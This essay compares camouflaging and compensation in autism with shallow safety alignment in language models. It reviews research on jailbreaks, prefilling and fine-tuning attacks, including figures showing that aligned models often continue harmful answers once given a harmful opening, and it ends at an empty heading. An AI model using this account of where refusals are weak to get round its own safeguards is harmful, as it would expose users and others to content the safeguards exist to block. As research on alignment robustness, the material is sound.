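# Shallow safety training in language models compared with social compensation in autism

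## Compensation in autism and safety training in language models

In the psychology of autism and other developmental conditions, compensation refers to the processes that improve a person's outward behaviour while the underlying cognitive difficulty persists. For example, an autistic person may get through an ordinary conversation by following rules worked out over many years, but still find it hard to tell what the other person is thinking. In safety training, developers teach a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse dangerous requests. In some models, this training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

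Compensation in autism and safety training in language models belong to different sciences, but both raise the question of whether practice or training that produces the wanted behaviour also changes whatever normally produces it. The answer should help predict where the behaviour will hold and where it will fail.

### Autism and theory of mind

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that clinicians diagnose from behaviour, based on difficulties in social communication and interaction together with repetitive behaviour and restricted interests. It varies widely between people and can look different at different ages. Nel, Spedding and Malcolm-Smith (2025), in *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies*, prefer to call it a neurodevelopmental status. They describe autistic people as having their own social needs, sensory processing and need for predictability, which may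 conflict with the majority's habits.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that autistic children systematically fail the false-belief task, in which a child has to say what someone will think or do when that person believes something the child knows is false. The Transmitter's *Rebecca Saxe* page lists this finding as the first of its kind. Many psychologists later explained the social side of autism by a deficit in theory of mind.

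That explanation is disputed. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, argues that theory-of-mind deficits are neither unique to autistic people nor universal among them, and that philosophers who repeat that autistic people "lack" a theory of mind are wrong. Nel and colleagues add that misunderstanding runs both ways. An autistic and a non-autistic person each have to infer what the other means, but the non-autistic person has the social power, so the autistic person ends up doing all the work. The research on compensation is compatible with these objections because it depends only on the weaker claim that some autistic people find it hard to read other minds intuitively, and that some of them behave as if they did not.

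### Masking, camouflaging and compensation

Camouflaging covers everything people do to hide autistic traits or appear non-autistic, from suppressing repetitive movements to rehearsing small talk. It includes both masking and compensation.

*Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to cope with trouble telling a joke from a lie. One is masking, in which the person copies others and laughs when they laugh. The other is compensation, in which the person uses conscious reasoning where other people use intuition. The person applies a rule that a non-literal statement is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing and probably a lie otherwise. This rule gives an answer even when there is nobody else to copy, but it would mistake a deadpan joke for a lie.

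The distinction also appeared in people's descriptions of themselves. In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019) asked open-ended questions of 136 adults with social difficulties, of whom 58 had an autism diagnosis and 19 more identified as autistic. In these accounts, compensation generated new social behaviour, while masking increased or reduced existing behaviour, as when someone talks less or smiles more. The autistic adults in *Putting on My Best Normal*, an earlier study of camouflaging, often called their compensatory techniques "rules", and many kept a mental list of which facial expression suited which situation.

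People compensate for good reasons, but it often harms them. Participants in the 2019 study cited bullying, wanting friends and needing a job, and many linked the effort to exhaustion, anxiety and depression. They also missed out on help because colleagues and doctors did not see their difficulties. "Just because we hide them doesn't mean they don't exist," wrote a diagnosed woman in her forties.

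Researchers do not use the three words consistently. Livingston and Happé (2017) set out the working definition in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, and they counted simple suppression as compensation too. They also described laughing when others laugh as easier to learn than working out why a joke is funny. Fradera (2017), summarising that paper for the British Psychological Society in *The concept of "compensation" makes sense of several autism puzzles*, accordingly classes joining in with other people's laughter as shallow compensation, the simple and inflexible kind, whereas the 2018 paper calls it masking. Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley (2026) reviewed 389 studies in *Camouflaging and autism* and found that 59.1% used several such terms interchangeably, while 19.0% used separate terms for distinct kinds of behaviour.

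The 2017 definition is the most useful for a comparison with machines because it depends on a mismatch between behaviour and underlying ability, not on the name of the strategy. Livingston and Happé took it from dyslexia. Some dyslexic children read normally by adulthood, but their reading slows under time pressure, and sensitive tests such as rapid picture naming still reveal trouble with processing speech sounds. An ordinary reading test would not reveal this difficulty, just as watching behaviour alone cannot reveal compensation in autism. Researchers have to measure the behaviour and the underlying ability separately and look for a gap.

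Arnold, who is autistic, and colleagues object to the word "compensation". They argue that it implies a baseline of dysfunction for the person to get around, and that non-autistic children also learn social skills through many of the same strategies, such as rehearsing, imitating and following a model. An autistic adult who uses these strategies may simply be learning. This is a stronger objection to questionnaires that count any rehearsed behaviour as compensation than to the 2017 definition, which requires separate evidence that the difficulty persists. The warning is still fair, and it applies to models too, because the fact that a behaviour was learned does not show that an underlying ability is missing.

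### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

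A language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. A reply that opens with an apology is therefore likely to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" is likely to continue as an answer.

Language models are first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) remarks that filling in a single missing word of a story can require grammar, causality, sociology and arguably theory of mind. Pretraining produces a base model, which is a poor assistant because it continues text. Given a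 question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another.

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to conversation. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are prompts paired with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies just as it earlier learned to predict web pages.

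Developers next train the model on preferences. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Much of the method's appeal is that picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. A related technique, direct preference optimization, uses the same choices without a separate reward model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, another model, rather than a person, compares the replies against a written list of principles.

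Developers call a pretrained network an aligned model once they have trained it further to be helpful and safe. Most of what the model knows comes from pretraining. During the further training, people and programs judge only the text of its replies, so they reward a good reply regardless of how the network produced it. They are in a similar position to a clinician who can see only a person's behaviour.

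### Refusals and ways around them

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, usually because the developer has ruled out that kind of help, such as help with making a weapon. Developers teach refusals with the methods above, by training the model on examples of dangerous requests answered with polite refusals and by rewarding it for refusing such requests rather than complying.

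Several kinds of attack aim to undo safety training. A jailbreak is any input designed to make an aligned model produce what it was trained to refuse. Prefilling means supplying the opening of the model's reply, so that the model continues from words it did not generate. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further on examples that weaken or remove its refusals. These attacks matter to the comparison with compensation mainly as tests, because they put the model in situations unlike those in which it learned to refuse.

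### What the comparison claims

Most people who laugh at the right moment do so because they understand what the speaker meant. Someone who learns through practice to laugh at the right moments may have become better at understanding speakers. Or they may have learned when to laugh in some other way, and still find it as hard as before to work out what other people think or mean. An observer could not tell which had happened by watching the person in situations they had practised for.

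The same doubt arises over a model that declines to explain how to make a poison. A person would normally decline because they understood the harm, and would stop halfway through an explanation if they only then realized the danger. Training may have given the model something that works like this understanding, so that the danger of the content affects the reply at every point. Or it may have taught the model to respond with an apology when a request resembles those in its training examples. A standard set of dangerous requests would not distinguish the two cases, because the model would get full marks in both.

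The comparison concerns how a behaviour relates to its source, but what persists differs between the two cases. An autistic person who compensates still has the underlying difficulty, while a safety-trained model still has the ability to write harmful text, along with whatever originally made such text a likely continuation. The comparison can still hold if the mismatch between behaviour and source has similar consequences in both cases, such as failure in unfamiliar settings. Whether it does must be tested with evidence.

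The comparison does not require models to be like autistic people. The idea of compensation did not begin with autism. Livingston and Happé describe its use in research on recovery from brain injury and on ageing, where older adults match younger ones on a task by drawing on additional brain regions. Applying the term to both older adults and dyslexic readers does not imply that the two groups are alike. LaCroix's complaint that philosophers have used autism as a stock thought experiment is a good reason to keep the claim narrow. It would also be a mistake to let suspicion of a model's refusals extend to autistic people. Compensation in autism concerns how someone works out what others think and feel, and is not evidence of bad motives. Participants' reasons for making the effort in the study by Livingston, Shah and Happé included a wish not to hurt anyone's feelings.

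### Earlier versions of the comparison

Autism came up in discussions of AI alignment before chatbots were widespread, mostly as evidence about how minds model other minds. Commenters on Berg's (2021) LessWrong post, *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, debated whether understanding a person requires a specialized mental mechanism or the same general model-building used to understand a car engine. One commenter reported that two autistic people had independently described learning to predict others much as they would learn to predict any other system.

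The closest precedent is an Alignment Forum post, *the preference fulfillment hypothesis*, which contains both halves of the comparison but doesn't quite connect them. It says that ChatGPT may be "an alien entity wearing a human-like mask". It also says that autistic people "had to compensate" for a lack of intuitive social modelling by building explicit models of what drives others, and that some ended up understanding people better than those who never needed such models. The author took this as an encouraging sign that a mind with an unusual design can still learn to model people well. A commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that an AI, with no human evolutionary history, would be in an exaggerated version of the autistic person's position and would need an explicit model for everything. The author replied that AI had recently become good at Go, language and art, which people once thought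 required human intuition, and might become good at social understanding too. Another commenter asked whether anyone should trust the added concern for human wishes "to work out of distribution", meaning in situations unlike those in training.

The mask in that post comes from a popular internet drawing of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, with a smiling face tied on by preference training. This mask has little to do with masking in autism, where a person adjusts behaviour that is already their own. Anthropic has since published a more careful account, the persona selection model. According to this model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant. How much of the network's behaviour that character explains remains open. On one extreme view, something with its own aims plays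 the character, as in the drawing. On the other, the network only runs the character, as a computer runs a program. Compensation is a more modest idea than the first view, because a gap between behaviour and its source doesn't require a hidden agent with its own aims.

None of these analogies and arguments comes with an experiment. No published study appears to have directly tested the comparison between compensation in autism and safety training in language models. The relevant evidence comes from psychologists and machine-learning researchers working separately on their own questions.

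## What the clinical account predicts

Evidence about autism or refusals can test the comparison only if the comparison makes definite predictions. Livingston and Happé's 2017 framework is the best source of these. It defines compensation and describes what researchers should find if a person is compensating and what they should find if the difficulty has gone.

### Four ways to improve

Livingston and Happé began with "compensated" dyslexia and considered three explanations for why some dyslexic children come to read well. The children's difficulty with speech sounds might have disappeared, it might have been a delay that they outgrew, or they might read as adults by a route that depends less on speech sounds. The difficulty still shows on sensitive tests, which is evidence against the first two explanations. The third fits better, because compensated readers report relying on visual imagery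 and on the meaning of the surrounding words. Their brain scans generally show less activity than usual in areas that process speech sounds and more in others, such as the right inferior frontal gyrus.

By the same reasoning, an autistic person's social behaviour might improve through shallow compensation, deep compensation, genuine remediation or delayed maturation. In genuine remediation, the difficulty with theory of mind has resolved. In delayed maturation, theory of mind develops late, perhaps too late for the brain to connect it with other abilities in the usual way.

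Livingston and Happé compare shallow compensation to a blind person's white stick, which helps the person avoid obstacles but provides nothing like sight. They compare deep compensation to echolocation, which uses echoes to build a detailed sense of the surrounding space. Both people might cross a room without bumping into anything, but the one using echoes would also know roughly how big the room was and where the furniture stood. Making eye contact on purpose is shallow compensation if the person learns nothing from the other's eyes. An autistic woman who answered the 2019 survey by Livingston and colleagues described something closer to deep compensation. She stored "little patterns in each person and the context" and used them later to work out what someone might be feeling.

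The framework gives each of the four explanations its own expected pattern of evidence:

| Explanation | Social behaviour | Theory-of-mind tests | Brain activity | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow compensation | Good in structured settings, but fails when everyday cues are fast or ambiguous | Clear difficulty on sensitive tests; may pass explicit ones by logical reasoning | Patterns associated with autism persist | Effortful; breaks down under stress; may harm mental health |
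| Deep compensation | Good in structured and everyday settings | No clear difficulty, but answers may be slow | An unusual route or extra effort | May not harm mental health |
| Genuine remediation | Good in structured and everyday settings | No difficulty on explicit or sensitive tests | Unknown | No more effortful than for non-autistic people |
| Delayed maturation | Good in structured settings, but may fail in complex ones | No clear difficulty, but slower and with less use of several cues at once | Unknown | Skills appear in the usual order, but late |

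Livingston and Happé called these distinctions hypothetical and wrote that they "require empirical testing". At the time, nobody had studied compensation in autism directly.

Behaviour alone cannot separate the four explanations. Someone who copes in a quiet clinic but struggles at a party might be compensating shallowly or might have developed theory of mind late. Someone who copes in both places might be compensating deeply or might no longer have the difficulty. Theory-of-mind tests are more useful for telling the first two explanations apart than the last two, because a person who compensates deeply may also pass them. Livingston and Happé therefore suggest also measuring response times, brain activity and performance while doing two tasks at once. Deep compensation is still hard to rule out, because a researcher can always suppose that someone who does well everywhere is using an unusual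 route. The idea is therefore useful only when there is separate evidence of that route.

The framework also implies that how severe someone's autism looks is a poor guide to the underlying difficulty. Livingston and Happé illustrate this with a drawing of five imaginary people, each with a weight representing the difficulty and a balloon representing the compensation. A person with a heavy weight and a large balloon can float as high as someone with a light weight and a small balloon.

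### The study of 136 adolescents

Livingston and colleagues looked for people who compensate in a 2018 study of 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15. Of these, 101 met the criteria for autism and 35 met looser criteria for the "broader autism phenotype", a milder set of autistic traits. The researchers found them through a large population study of twins, which matters because the people who compensate best are the least likely to turn up at a clinic.

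To measure theory of mind, the researchers showed each adolescent four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels. The adolescent described what had happened, and a rater gave 2 points for recognising the key mental state, 1 for missing the critical point and 0 for a completely inaccurate description. Few people can have learned rules for interpreting the mental states of triangles, so the test should be hard to pass with rehearsed strategies. The researchers measured social behaviour with the social part of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a standard assessment in which a trained examiner interacts one-to-one with the person in a quiet room. A higher ADOS score means more autistic social behaviour.

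They then divided the adolescents twice. Theory of mind counted as good if the triangles score was above 4, the median for 75 non-autistic adolescents of similar age, IQ and background. Social behaviour counted as good if the ADOS score was 7 or lower, 7 being the median for the autistic participants. This produced four groups, whose average scores were as follows:

| Group | Number | Triangles (0–8, higher is better) | ADOS social score (lower is better) | Social symptoms rated by parents (lower is better) | IQ | Executive function (0–100) | Self-reported anxiety (0–108) |
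|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compensation | 40 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 85.5 | 74.8 | 23.3 |
| High compensation | 42 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 31.3 |
| Deep compensation | 34 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 101.9 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| Unknown | 20 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 97.1 | 80.8 | 23.2 |

The main comparison was between the high and low compensators, who both did poorly with the triangles but behaved very differently with the examiner. High compensators scored eight or nine points higher on both verbal and non-verbal IQ, though only the verbal difference was statistically significant. They also had better executive function, the ability to plan, resist impulses and switch between tasks. After adjusting for verbal IQ, this difference was 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. These results fit the idea that high compensators learn social rules and keep track of when to apply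 them.

High compensators also reported more anxiety, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (d = 0.53, p = .054). Their parents did not report significantly more anxiety in their children than the parents of low compensators did. Livingston and colleagues suspect that the parents underestimated it.

The two groups with good theory of mind did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Livingston and colleagues concluded that IQ, executive function and anxiety are linked specifically to compensating rather than to good social behaviour in general. The effect sizes support this conclusion better for executive function than for IQ. The gap between those two groups was close to zero for executive function (d = 0.07), but for IQ it was 0.31, compared with 0.47 between high and low compensators. With only 20 people in one group, the study could easily have missed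 a modest difference.

A simpler explanation is that high compensators have milder autism. Livingston and colleagues argue against this because high and low compensators did not differ significantly in theory of mind, non-social symptoms or attention to detail. But the high compensators' average scores suggested milder autism on the triangles task (d = 0.4) and on one of two tests of attention to detail (d = 0.44), and a study with groups of about 40 would fail to detect a real difference of that size more than half the time. Milder autism could therefore explain some of the difference in social behaviour, but probably not all of the nearly eight-point difference in ADOS scores.

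The cut-offs are another weakness. Hannon, Mandy and Hull (2022), in *A comparison of methods for measuring camouflaging in autism*, point out that the same adolescent could land in a different group if the rest of the sample changed. The theory-of-mind cut-off is also so high that about half of non-autistic adolescents would count as having "poor" theory of mind. Of the participants' 67 non-autistic twins, 29 scored at or below it, which Livingston and colleagues read as a hint of hidden difficulties. But at least as many would do so in an ordinary group of adolescents of that size.

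The group names are also interpretations, because nobody observed the high compensators using a strategy. Hannon and colleagues found that a measure based on the gap between behaviour and underlying traits had a correlation of only 0.20 with autistic young people's own reports of camouflaging, and 0.46 with their parents' reports. The study of adolescents measured its participants at only one point in their lives, so it cannot show what caused what. Compensating may make people anxious, or anxious people may try harder to compensate. Years of successful conversation might also improve the skills that IQ tests measure.

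Parents' ratings suggest that compensation may also work outside the test room. In King's College London's *High IQ autistic people learn social skills at a price*, a news release about the study, Lucy Livingston limited the finding to "a structured social situation". But parents, who see their children in many situations, also rated high compensators as having fewer social symptoms than low compensators. Their ratings of high compensators were about as good as those of the "deep" group, although the framework predicts that deep compensation works better in everyday life. *Camouflaging in Autism* (2020) applied the same high and low grouping to 161 young people, using a different assessment of social skills. *Neurobiology of cognitive abilities in early childhood autism* cites it as showing better social engagement and communication among those who camouflage or compensate more.

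These results are evidence that shallow compensation does not fail as soon as the person leaves the clinic. They don't show whether it fails in unfamiliar situations, because home is usually the person's most familiar place.

### From people to models

Six predictions follow from the framework. Livingston and Happé wrote about people, so applying their ideas to a language model requires deciding what corresponds to the underlying difficulty. The base model's tendency to continue a harmful text once it has begun is a better counterpart than knowledge of dangerous subjects alone. A chemist who refuses to make a poison still knows how to make one, and that knowledge doesn't make the refusal shallow. Safety training is shallow in this sense if it leaves the tendency to continue largely intact and only prevents the model from starting.

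Prediction 1 is that the behaviour holds in familiar, structured settings and fails in new ones, because shallow strategies are inflexible. A rule for when to laugh or how long to hold someone's gaze works only in situations like the ones it was devised for. Livingston and Happé suggest that the ADOS may be close to an ideal setting for such rules, with one trained partner, a set structure and no background noise. If the prediction holds for models, a model will refuse a dangerous request phrased like those in its safety training but will often comply when the same request comes in an unusual form or partway through an unfamiliar task. Equally reliable refusals in both settings would count against the prediction. The test requires that the model understand the unusual version, since it cannot recognise a dangerous request in a language it cannot read.

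Confirming Prediction 1 would be weak evidence on its own, because delayed maturation also predicts trouble in complex situations, and almost any skill gets worse in conditions very different from those in which it was practiced. The comparison with compensation is informative only if the failures are accompanied by evidence that the original tendency has survived.

Prediction 2 is that understanding appears when someone asks for it but not unprompted. In the framework, an autistic person may use logical reasoning to answer a direct question about a character's beliefs, yet struggle on tests that ask no question and record where the person looks. *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* reports this kind of split in an eye-tracking experiment. A model would show the same pattern if it correctly judged a request to be dangerous when asked, but carried out the request when nobody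 asked whether it was dangerous. The test has to use the same requests both times, because a model that cannot recognise a request as dangerous even when asked lacks the understanding altogether, which is a different problem. The prediction fails if, with few exceptions, a model refuses the requests it judges dangerous.

### Strain and what remains underneath

Prediction 3 is that the behaviour breaks down under strain. Livingston and Happé reason that compensating uses general mental resources, such as attention and working memory, in place of the specialised social ones other people use. General resources are limited and shared with other tasks, so stress, tiredness or a second task should leave less for compensating. Participants in the 2019 survey by Livingston and colleagues reported similar effects from their own experience.

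A model does not get tired or anxious, so only part of this reasoning carries over. The closest equivalent to strain is a heavy demand on processing, such as a very long conversation, many instructions at once or a difficult task alongside the dangerous request. Shallow safety training should then produce fewer refusals as the load increases. But a heavy load also makes models worse at many other things, including arithmetic and following instructions, so a drop in refusals is not enough to show that the training is shallow. The framework predicts that people whose difficulty has truly resolved will do as well as non-autistic people when they have to do two things at once. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a model by measuring its refusals against its other abilities under the same load. If refusals held steady, or declined no faster than everything else, that would count against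 Prediction 3. A short, cleverly worded prompt that gets past a refusal is weak evidence about strain, because it adds hardly any load.

Prediction 4 is that sensitive tests show the underlying difficulty unchanged. This is central to the definition, because compensation requires a persisting difficulty. A sensitive test has to bypass the learned strategy, as rapid picture naming does in dyslexia and as the triangles were meant to do in the study of adolescents. In a model, the learned strategy may be to open with a refusal, so a sensitive test would test what follows the opening. One way is to place the model partway into a harmful reply and compare its next-token probabilities with those of its base model. If safety training is shallow, the probabilities should be nearly the same. If the aligned model is instead much more likely than the base model to stop or change course, however far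 into the reply it is, then training has changed the tendency itself, and Prediction 4 fails.

Prediction 4 should be easier to settle for models than for people, because researchers can keep a copy of the base model and give it the same test as the aligned one. Psychologists have no earlier copy of a person to test, and even following someone from childhood means comparing scores on different tests, taken years apart by someone who has changed in many other ways. The main risk with models is choosing a test that detects only knowledge. For instance, a probe that finds information about poisons inside an aligned model does not show that the model still tends to share it.

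### General ability and deep compensation

Prediction 5 is that general ability improves the behaviour without removing the difficulty. The high compensators' higher IQ and better executive function support this, but the wider evidence is mixed. *A systematic review of social camouflaging in autistic adults and youth* describes the findings on IQ, executive function and theory of mind as inconsistent. *Cognitive Predictors of Self-Reported Camouflaging in Autistic Adolescents* (Hull, Petrides and Mandy, 2021) reports that, among 58 adolescents, those with fewer executive difficulties reported more compensation, but IQ and theory of mind made no difference. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* (Livingston, Shah and colleagues, 2020) used education as a stand-in for IQ. Among its 117 participants, better-educated people reported using somewhat more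 of the shallow strategies (r = .25) but no more of the deep ones (r = .02).

The largest of these studies, *Executive Function and Social Cognition Performance Predicts Social Difficulty for Autistic Adults* (Wong, Boulton and colleagues, 2025), tested 305 autistic adults. It found that executive function and the ability to read other people each independently predicted the difficulties a clinician observed. Executive function was therefore linked to better behaviour by some path other than better social understanding, as Prediction 5 requires. However, adults with higher IQ also did better on the tests of social understanding. They may have reasoned their way to the answers, as the framework allows, or they may have understood people better.

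Results in children conflict as well. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* reports that early social features of autism predicted young children's later everyday functioning only when their general skills were far below the level expected for their age. This suggests that the more able children were compensating. But an earlier study of nine-year-olds, which the same paper discusses, linked autism features to everyday functioning only in children with an IQ above 80.

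For models, Prediction 5 is that more capable ones will do better on ordinary safety tests, while the tendency to continue harmful text will remain just as strong. Finding that capability makes no difference to refusals, or that the tendency weakens as models become more capable, would count against the prediction. A fair test would give the same safety training to models of different capability. Comparing an old chatbot with a new one would not work, because developers usually change the safety training too.

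Prediction 6 is that deep compensation should hold up better than shallow compensation but may be slower. A person who can work out what someone else believes, even by an unusual route, can rely on that ability when a situation matches no rule. The evidence for this is mainly self-reported. But an experienced person may lose little or no speed, because the table of strategies in the 2020 study by Livingston and colleagues describes deep strategies as challenging to devise at first but capable of becoming automatic with time.

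The equivalent of deep compensation in a model is safety training that affects the whole reply, or that teaches the model to work out what a request would lead to before answering. Such a model should keep refusing in more of the situations where shallow training fails, including when someone else has supplied the opening of its reply. It may also need more computation, for example to write out its reasoning first. If it failed in new situations as often as a shallowly trained model, Prediction 6 would be wrong. A quick and robust model would not refute the prediction, because under the framework deep compensation may be slow but does not have to be. Researchers must identify the deeper training by how it works, before they know whether the model keeps refusing, because otherwise the prediction could become true by definition.

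## Refusals concentrated in the first words of a reply

Researchers can test Prediction 4 by supplying the opening of a model's reply and seeing how the model continues. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave refusal openings to base models and harmful openings to aligned ones. They found that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, and called this shallow safety alignment.

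### Supplying the opening

The test set was HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

These stock phrases can prevent most harmful replies even in a model with no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made it start with one of five refusal openings, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. It was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually go on declining. Safety training could therefore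 get most of its effect just by making a few opening words more likely.

For the reverse test, the researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the same instructions. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each answer and let it continue. Its rate of harmful output rose from near zero to 42.1% after five tokens, then more slowly to 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

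The opening can also go wrong even when no one supplies it. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, and varying the settings that control this randomness produced harmful output for 54.9% of the instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that when a reply happens to miss its usual refusal opening, it may carry on into an answer.

But the same results suggest that training changed more than the opening words of a reply. When both models' replies were started with the same refusals, the aligned Llama-2 produced no harmful replies, while the base model still produced some. Even when its replies were started with 40 harmful tokens, the aligned model was harmful less often (57.0%) than the base model was with none (68.6%). The fairest comparison would give the base model the same harmful openings, which would probably widen the gap.

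### Measuring the change at each token

Counting harmful replies shows where protection fails, but not how much training changed the model at each point. For that, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At position k in a reply, it is

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models have read the same prompt and the same first k − 1 tokens of the reply. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

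Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. Training raises the chance of a refusal from 0.10 to 0.98 and changes nothing afterwards. The divergence at the first position is then

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.24 − 0.08 = 2.16 nats

and it is zero at every later position. In ordinary use this model looks very safe, because it now starts to answer only 2% of the time instead of 90%. But if someone else supplies the start of an answer, it continues exactly as the base model would.

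Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers in Llama-2 and Gemma. In both, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They also found that further training that removed a model's refusals changed the first few tokens most.

Predictable text is unlikely to be the main reason that divergence is low late in a reply. Forty tokens into a set of instructions, the next word may be so obvious that any two competent models would predict it. But the paper also reports that training Llama-2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer sharply increased the late divergence on the same kind of text. Ordinary safety training had therefore changed the model's late predictions much less than it could have.

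The measure has two other limits. It gives the size of a change but not its direction, so a model that became more harmful could score as high as one that became safer. It also depends on the text used to compare the models. Two models can make similar predictions along a harmful answer but very different ones along a refusal, which may be why the aligned Llama-2 did better than its base model after the same refusal opening.

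### Why training leaves later words alone

Qi and colleagues suggest that refusals are concentrated in the first words of a reply because of how models are trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and people rarely write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure scores replies that the model writes itself. Once the model always refuses immediately, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

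The preference data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate study by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the features distinguishing a preferred reply from a rejected one are often concentrated in the early tokens.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the point about reinforcement learning. It assumes a function that gives each complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average score plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Young proves that if h(t) is the harm expected once the first t tokens are fixed, the training signal at position t is the covariance between h(t) and the gradient of the log-probability of the token at that position. This means training can make a token less likely only if choosing it leads to more expected harm than the alternatives.

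In the two-opening example, suppose every refusal scores 0 and every other reply scores 1. Before training, the expected harm is 0.90. The first token changes it to 0 or 1, and later tokens don't change it. Because the expected harm no longer varies, its covariance with anything is zero. Later positions therefore get no training signal, and the penalty keeps the model's predictions there the same as the base model's. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the "harm horizon".

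Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. This follows only if the opening of a reply fully determines whether the reply is harmful. In Llama-2-7B-Chat it didn't, since replies that began with five harmful tokens turned out harmful 42.1% of the time. A second result in the paper covers such cases, showing that the training signal at a position is weak whenever the token there settles little of the remaining uncertainty about harm. Young also averages over replies that the model itself writes, so a half-written harmful answer counts for little once the model rarely starts one. The argument is therefore better at explaining why training puts little pressure on later tokens than at showing that the pressure must be zero.

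In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyse supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization instead. They start from the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. If it already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal after the first few words, training on those later words changes it very little. They assume that after some position the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its next-token probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C. They extend the result to many training steps by assuming small steps and bounded derivatives.

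Lyu and colleagues' measurements support only a looser version of this. On 256 harmful instructions paired with replies, the base models' probability for the exact next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C itself, so the theorem no longer guarantees that later gradients are small. The general idea may still be right, since several next words can continue the same refusal, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

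In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue less formally that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context.

Writing from left to right may not be the whole reason, however. *A2D* (2025) repeated the divergence test on diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a reply over several steps and not necessarily in order. On 150 harmful prompts, safety training had the most effect in the early steps and less in later ones. Unless those early steps mostly fill in the opening words, this result fits Young's argument better than the other two, because Young's argument depends on when the harm becomes settled.

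### A small difference that may still matter

Bach and colleagues found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model than Llama-2. The later divergence is low but clearly above zero, and it is unclear whether it is related to safety.

It might not. A language model uses the same internal numbers at every position, so changing them to produce refusals at the start also disturbs its later predictions. Young shows that beyond the harm horizon this side effect would be unrelated to harm. In a separate analysis, Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model still favoured over the aligned one, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. (That analysis paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of generation.)

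Another of their experiments suggests that the difference does matter. At each step, they penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, which exaggerated the changes made by training. Harmful output after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most general benchmarks hardly changed. If the two models had been identical after the opening, the penalty would have had no effect. However, the fifth token is still early in a reply, where the divergence is higher. The penalty also pushed the model far from its usual behaviour, to a divergence of between 6 and 10. The result shows that some useful change extends past the fourth token, but not that it extends through the whole reply.

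### Whether newer models show the same pattern

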